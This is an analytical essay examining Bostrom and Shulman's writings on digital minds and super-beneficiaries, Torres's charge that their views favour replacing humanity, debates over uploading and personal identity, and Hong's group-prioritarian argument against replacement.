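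Designing digital minds to accept human privilege raises the ethical worry that engineered consent means little. Parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object to editing a child's genes to guarantee that respect. The editing happens before the child exists and bypasses the child's own mind and will. A designer who built this acceptance into digital minds would be doing something similar.

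Shulman and Bostrom say they cannot fully evaluate the worry, but they offer two replies. First, parents can leave a child's natural default alone, but a programmer has to choose some preferences for an AI and might reasonably choose ones with good consequences. Second, engineered humans might have deeper desires that conflict with the engineered ones, and so feel crushing guilt or sacrifice too much for others. Designers might avoid this in a digital mind by making it more unified, or by adding respect for humans with such a "light touch" that it hardly interferes with the mind's other projects.

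The reply about defaults shows that designers must choose some preferences for the minds they create, but not that they may choose whichever preferences benefit themselves. A slaveholder who could design contented slaves would also have to give them some preferences. The reply about inner conflict is stronger, though it depends on technology that does not yet exist.

In "Propositions", Bostrom and Shulman say that informed consent is not enough to protect AIs, since one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". They also say that nobody should make a mind whose life would probably be wretched, even if it would be glad to exist. In the interview, Shulman discussed a harder case from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, about an AI created to love its mission of descending into the sun and sending back data. Schwitzgebel feels torn, because people would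 admire an astronaut who made the same sacrifice. Shulman said it may be acceptable to deal with a consenting mind even if creating a mind with those desires was wrong.

Someone concerned for digital minds could fairly complain that this plan favors humans. That complaint is useful evidence in the dispute with Torres, because authors who wanted digital minds to replace humanity would have little reason to defend building respect for human rights into them.

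### Later statements by Bostrom and Shulman

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what could give life meaning after technology has solved humanity's practical problems. The question assumes that people will still exist, although they need not remain biologically human. He told Vikas Shah in the interview *Nick Bostrom* that a future with a massive oppressed class of digital beings could not count as a utopia, and that "we want it to be good for all kinds of minds". On his website, he writes that AIs with moral status will require a "modus vivendi", an arrangement that lets parties with different interests live together.

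Bostrom also denies on the website that he is a "gung-ho transhumanist" or a "consequentialist fanatic". He explains that many of his papers explore what follows from a particular set of assumptions, and that his overall views are more tentative. His description of himself is not decisive, but it is consistent with the sentence about letting humanity perish, which he and Shulman explicitly attribute to a simple utilitarian perspective.

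*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a working paper on when to launch superintelligent AI, is the best recent test of how Bostrom weighs existing humans. He judges the timing by the interests of people alive now, so a successor's happiness doesn't count in the calculation. He sets aside digital minds with moral status as one of several "arcane" considerations, which he calls relevant and important but harder to analyze.

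In Bostrom's simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. A successful launch lets medicine hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years, and a failed launch kills everyone at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how much success extends life. It would fall to about 33% if success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years. In Bostrom's more complicated models, which allow for safety research, delaying is often best, typically by a few months or years.

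Bostrom opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by warning that it leaves out other important factors, and he does not present 97% as an acceptable risk all things considered. Even so, the paper shows that concern for existing people can lead to a different choice than concern for the human species. Under the simplest model, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would be worthwhile, because the model counts the years that living people might gain and gives no separate weight to humanity's survival.

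## Where the two readings part

Bostrom's critics and defenders disagree about how much weight to give warnings like the one he attaches to his timing paper. This disagreement also affects how to read the harshest sentence in the digital-minds papers.

### Stating an implication and endorsing it

In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres wrote that in Bostrom's framework "priority number one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, pointed out that the quoted sentence was Bostrom's and that Torres had cut its opening words, "for standard utilitarians". She argued that Bostrom was exploring what follows from one ethical view without endorsing it. She added that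 he is not even a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their results.

Balwit's second example was Torres's quotation of Bostrom describing a recoverable disaster as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next line, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps people should simply regard both the collapse of civilization and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

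Torres answered in *A Harmful Idea* that the criticism was aimed at the view Bostrom articulates, not at Bostrom himself, and that the philosopher Peter Singer discusses "Bostrom's view" in the same way. Torres also argued that total utilitarianism is integral to this kind of longtermism and provides most of its motivation, so restoring the missing words would not rescue it. Balwit had complained that Torres treated academic philosophy as direct advice. Torres replied that people who study existential risk do give advice, and that their advice has reached some of the most powerful people in the world, including Elon Musk.

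Torres is right that a critic can attack a theory through anyone's clear statement of it. But the quotation is then evidence about the theory, and showing what Bostrom wants also requires evidence that he accepts the theory. Balwit's correction is therefore decisive against the stronger charge, that Bostrom hopes for humanity's replacement, but does little to answer the complaint that utilitarianism has terrible implications.

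The sentence about letting humanity perish has the same structure. Shulman and Bostrom begin it with "From a simple utilitarian perspective", and a critic who left out those words would be making the same kind of cut that Balwit objected to. Critics can fairly cite the full sentence against simple utilitarianism, although Nozick had already made that point with his utility monster in 1974.

Torres's argument that utilitarianism is integral to the outlook is harder to dismiss. Deleting the sentence would not undermine the paper's recommendations, because Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise that people with different moral views could accept, and much of their argument concerns equal votes and welfare payments. But they clearly give total utilitarianism some weight, without endorsing it. They use it as one of two standards for judging the compromise, and in their abstract they write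 in their own voice that super-beneficiaries "could contribute immense value to the world". They take the value of such beings seriously, but they do not conclude that humans should die out to make room for them.

Balwit's defense does not apply to the line in "Propositions" that superintelligent digital minds "should be brought into existence". Bostrom and Shulman do not tie that line to a moral theory, so a critic who quotes it has not cut a qualification from the sentence. They do say that everything in the document is tentative, but someone who tentatively says that people should build superintelligent minds still shows a leaning toward building them, which someone who only says what utilitarians should do does not.

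A critic can therefore say that Bostrom and Shulman lean toward building such minds, as long as the critic also reports how tentative that leaning is. But it is not a commitment to replacing humans with those minds.

### Becoming posthuman and being replaced

Torres's case about Bostrom depends more on transhumanism than on utility monsters. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is a letter from an imagined posthuman to a present-day person, addressed to "Dear Human" and signed "Your Possible Future Self". The posthuman hopes the reader will grow into this very being, and also speaks for other inhabitants of Utopia. Some are the possible futures of living people or of children not yet born. Others are "possible artificial persons" whom humans might one day create, so a few of Utopia's residents may never have been human.

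The writer urges humans to change in three ways. They should secure their lives by defeating disease and aging, and eventually by moving their minds to "more durable media". They should expand their minds beyond any human genius, perhaps with new faculties unlike ours. And they should raise their well-being by removing the causes of suffering from the brain and cultivating enjoyments nobody has yet felt.

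The inhabitants of Utopia have so much pleasure that they keep silos of it and sprinkle it in their tea. The writer says that a human's best moment is no closer to their lives than the word "sun" in yellow ink is to the sun. Yet the writer also values understanding and wide experience, and calls the mind an end as well as a means. Because every emotion has a function, the writer advises humans to be cautious about engineering paradise until they have the wisdom to do it right.

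In the Current Affairs essay, Torres quotes the letter to describe a "techno-Utopian playground" of 10⁵⁸ simulated posthumans "awash in 'the pulsing ecstasy of love'". In the letter, the phrase about love describes ordinary human life. The writer asks whether the reader has ever known a moment of bliss, and gives love as an example, along with a conversation on a terrace and a prayer that felt heard. The number comes from Bostrom's other work, and nothing in the letter suggests that Utopia's inhabitants live in a simulation.

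The misplaced quotation barely affects Torres's general picture, since the writer does promise more bliss than any human has felt. Torres then asks whether someone pursuing such an end would rule out any means. Bostrom anticipates this worry by having an imagined reader object that the quest for utopia has been "a dangerous folly". The writer answers that this is not a bad way to think about it, fears that the pursuit will bring out the worst in people, and tells them to swerve if they smell their wings singeing. But the writer sets no firm limits on what they may do, and defines guilt in Utopia as the knowledge that "we could have created Utopia sooner", which could encourage haste.

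If the reader really becomes the writer, nobody has replaced the reader. The writer says the change can be as gradual as a baby growing into an adult, and the adult hasn't replaced the baby. Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious about how far this can go. They note that radical changes to a human psyche "would risk destroying personal-identity" or other properties of human nature that people value. They give this as one reason it may be easier to build a very happy digital mind from scratch than to make a human equally happy.

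Torres has a more direct argument about uploading, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. If the upload were you, any duplicate of the program would have an equal claim to be you. If one copy were in France and the other in China, you would be in two places at once. If one of them died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that selves cannot be duplicated and that an upload would therefore be someone else. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, whom Torres cites, calls uploading a sophisticated and expensive form of suicide.

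Bostrom and Shulman take the opposite view in "Propositions". They write that a brain emulation can "constitute survival" for the person emulated, much as someone survives a coma. They don't argue for this, and the comparison is weak because a coma patient wakes up with the same brain. Torres's argument is also incomplete, because it shows that two copies cannot both be you but not that a single upload with no rival would be someone else.

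Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that identity is not what matters in survival. If surgeons could transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, the two resulting people could not both be the original, but Parfit thought this would be about as good for the original as ordinary survival. One of Bostrom and Shulman's propositions fits this view. They say that moving a mind from one computer to another can satisfy its "prudential interests in survival". This phrase concerns what the mind has reason to care about and leaves open whether the mind is still the same one afterward. In a footnote to the earlier paper, they say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or another instance of the old one.

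Whether uploading would kill people depends on which side is right about identity. If all eight billion living people uploaded themselves and discarded their bodies, Bostrom and Shulman could say that everyone had survived, while Torres would have to say that everyone had died. *Homo sapiens* would be gone in either case, so Torres could call it a terminal extinction even if Bostrom and Shulman were right about identity. The texts show that Bostrom hopes individual people will make the transition and live to enjoy it, but not that those people would survive.

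### People who decline

Bostrom doesn't say in the letter how a person who refused the invitation would live. The letter's writer wants the reader to choose Utopia freely, and describes bodies there as made of flesh, "Or not, as the case may be". But no one in the letter has chosen to remain an ordinary human.

Bostrom and Shulman come closer to an answer in "Propositions". They treat posthuman development as an option and suggest that advanced AI could also give humans perfect health and extreme longevity. They mention uploading only as a condition for thinking much faster. They also worry that employers, religious authorities, friends and governments could push people into modifying their minds, and they say society may need stronger standards of informed consent.

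Bostrom and Shulman also warn that someone who misjudges the effects of a new motive may afterward be unwilling to remove it, because the motive itself makes them want to keep it. This weakens the letter's promise that anyone who visited Utopia for a day would call it home from then on, since a person whose mind had changed enough might say this about a bad change as readily as a good one. As a safeguard, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind, unlike a biological human, could keep an earlier saved version of itself, which would observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it.

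Requiring consent is not enough to protect people who decline to upload, because they must also be able to afford to stay human. If competition with digital minds drives wages below what it costs to sustain a human body, a person may have the legal right to remain human but no means of doing so. Uploading might then be the only way to keep living, or to leave behind someone who remembers having been that person. People's ability to decline therefore depends on humans keeping a secure share of resources.

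### If sharing cannot be secured

Shulman and Bostrom want people to plan a compromise in advance that would hold even when digital minds outnumber and outpace humans. They admit that describing a future in which both sides do well is the easier part. "The greater challenge" is to reach an arrangement that stably prevents either side from trampling the other later. Any guarantee for humans might fail, and both humans and digital minds might then lose what they were promised.

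Shulman and Bostrom want to reduce the chance of either side getting everything, but they do not say in either digital-minds paper which outcome would be worse.

A critic may find this silence troubling, since a person committed to human survival could easily have said so. But anyone who proposes a deal between two sides also has an innocent reason not to announce which side should win if the deal collapses. Bostrom and Shulman leave the forced choice posed by AI Frontiers unanswered, and their silence doesn't justify answering for them.

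They do say who should make sacrifices in some narrower conflicts. Shulman and Bostrom want any compromise to include measures against the mass production of extreme misery, "even at some cost to humans". Bostrom and Shulman also accept that society may have to restrict dangerous AIs for public safety. They add that society may owe those AIs compensation, and that developers could preserve copies of early systems so that they can be compensated once the danger has passed. Both humans and AIs would sacrifice something under these proposals, but the proposals don't settle which should survive if only one can.

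According to Shulman and Bostrom's summary, Agar argues in *Humanity's End* that humans have a moral reason to oppose creating beings with greater moral status, power and capacity for well-being than their own. Such beings would have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and once they existed, humans would be obliged to give up resources to them, perhaps everything.

This reason is at least "human-relative", meaning that humans have it because of their own position and a neutral observer might not share it. A parent's reason to put their own child first is similar. Agar's argument depends on posthumans mattering so much morally that humans could not justly refuse them, so it does not require anyone to deny that they would matter.

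The argument can guide a decision only before such beings exist, and one country's restraint would not stop another from building them. Shulman and Bostrom do not refute the argument, although they criticize the strict person-affecting view that someone might use to support it. In "Propositions", they adopt a milder version of the same precaution. They say people should prefer to create minds whose preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population, especially when the new minds would have greater power or moral status.

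### Hong's attempt to block replacement

In 2024, the philosopher Frank Hong tried to show that replacing humanity would make the world worse even if super-beneficiaries exist and their well-being fully counts. Hong assumes that only well-being has value and that acts should be judged only by their consequences. Humanity would be easier to defend by appealing to rights or to the special value of human culture, but that defense would not persuade people who reject those values.

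Hong begins with the case for replacement. Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing one human then turns one unit of well-being into 1,000. If each replacement makes the world better, replacing 100 humans one by one must end with the best world of all, which contains no humans.

Giving priority to the worse off does not stop this process. Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for less the better off its recipient already is, and they can represent this by taking the square root of each individual's well-being before adding up. The human then contributes 1 and each super-beneficiary contributes 10, so ten of them contribute 100 and the replacement is still an improvement. A strong person-affecting view does stop it, because no particular person benefits from a replacement. But that view also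 makes different populations incomparable, and Hong wants to be able to say that replacing humanity is worse.

Hong's solution, group prioritarianism, applies the square root to whole groups. Hong adds up the well-being of all humans and takes the square root, does the same for all super-beneficiaries, and then adds the two results. As a group becomes better off, each further unit of its well-being adds less to the value of the world. Hong supports this with the example of a choice between saving the last polar bears and building a mall on their habitat. Even if the mall would produce more total well-being, many people would think it worse to eliminate the bears, and concern for a badly off group could explain why.

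If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of resources. At 10,000 times, it gives them 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The table applies Hong's square-root formula to three divisions at 1,000 times human efficiency, counting each 1% of resources as one unit of human well-being.

| Division of resources | Value from humans | Value from super-beneficiaries | Total |
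|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | 0 | 316.2 | 316.2 |
| 0.1% to humans, the rest to super-beneficiaries | 0.3 | 316.1 | 316.4 |

Under the formula, losing humanity does make the outcome worse, but only by about 0.05%. A small doubt about the figures could outweigh such a small difference. Hong notes that a logarithm, which flattens out faster than a square root, would split resources almost equally between the two groups. Human survival is much more secure on that version, but the basic idea of group prioritarianism doesn't determine which curve is correct.

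The theory also depends on how one draws the groups. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if all minds form one group, it can become total utilitarianism, both of which favor replacement. Hong suggests drawing groups by the features that explain large gaps in well-being, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but does not offer a full theory.

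Hong adds a principle to avoid implying that people should create super-beneficiaries for the sake of having another happy group. Under this principle, populations that contain different groups are incomparable, so a world with humans and super-beneficiaries is neither better nor worse than a world with humans alone. Hong acknowledges an unwelcome consequence. If a government created a new group by oppressing some of its citizens, the world would not count as worse under the theory.

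If both groups already exist and sharing then fails, the square-root version no longer protects humans. Giving everything to super-beneficiaries scores 316 and giving everything to humans scores only 10, so under this version humans should yield. The logarithmic version favors neither group. If one group had to survive on a given tiny fraction of resources, the total would be the same whichever group it was, because the super-beneficiaries' greater efficiency adds the same fixed amount to the score in both cases.
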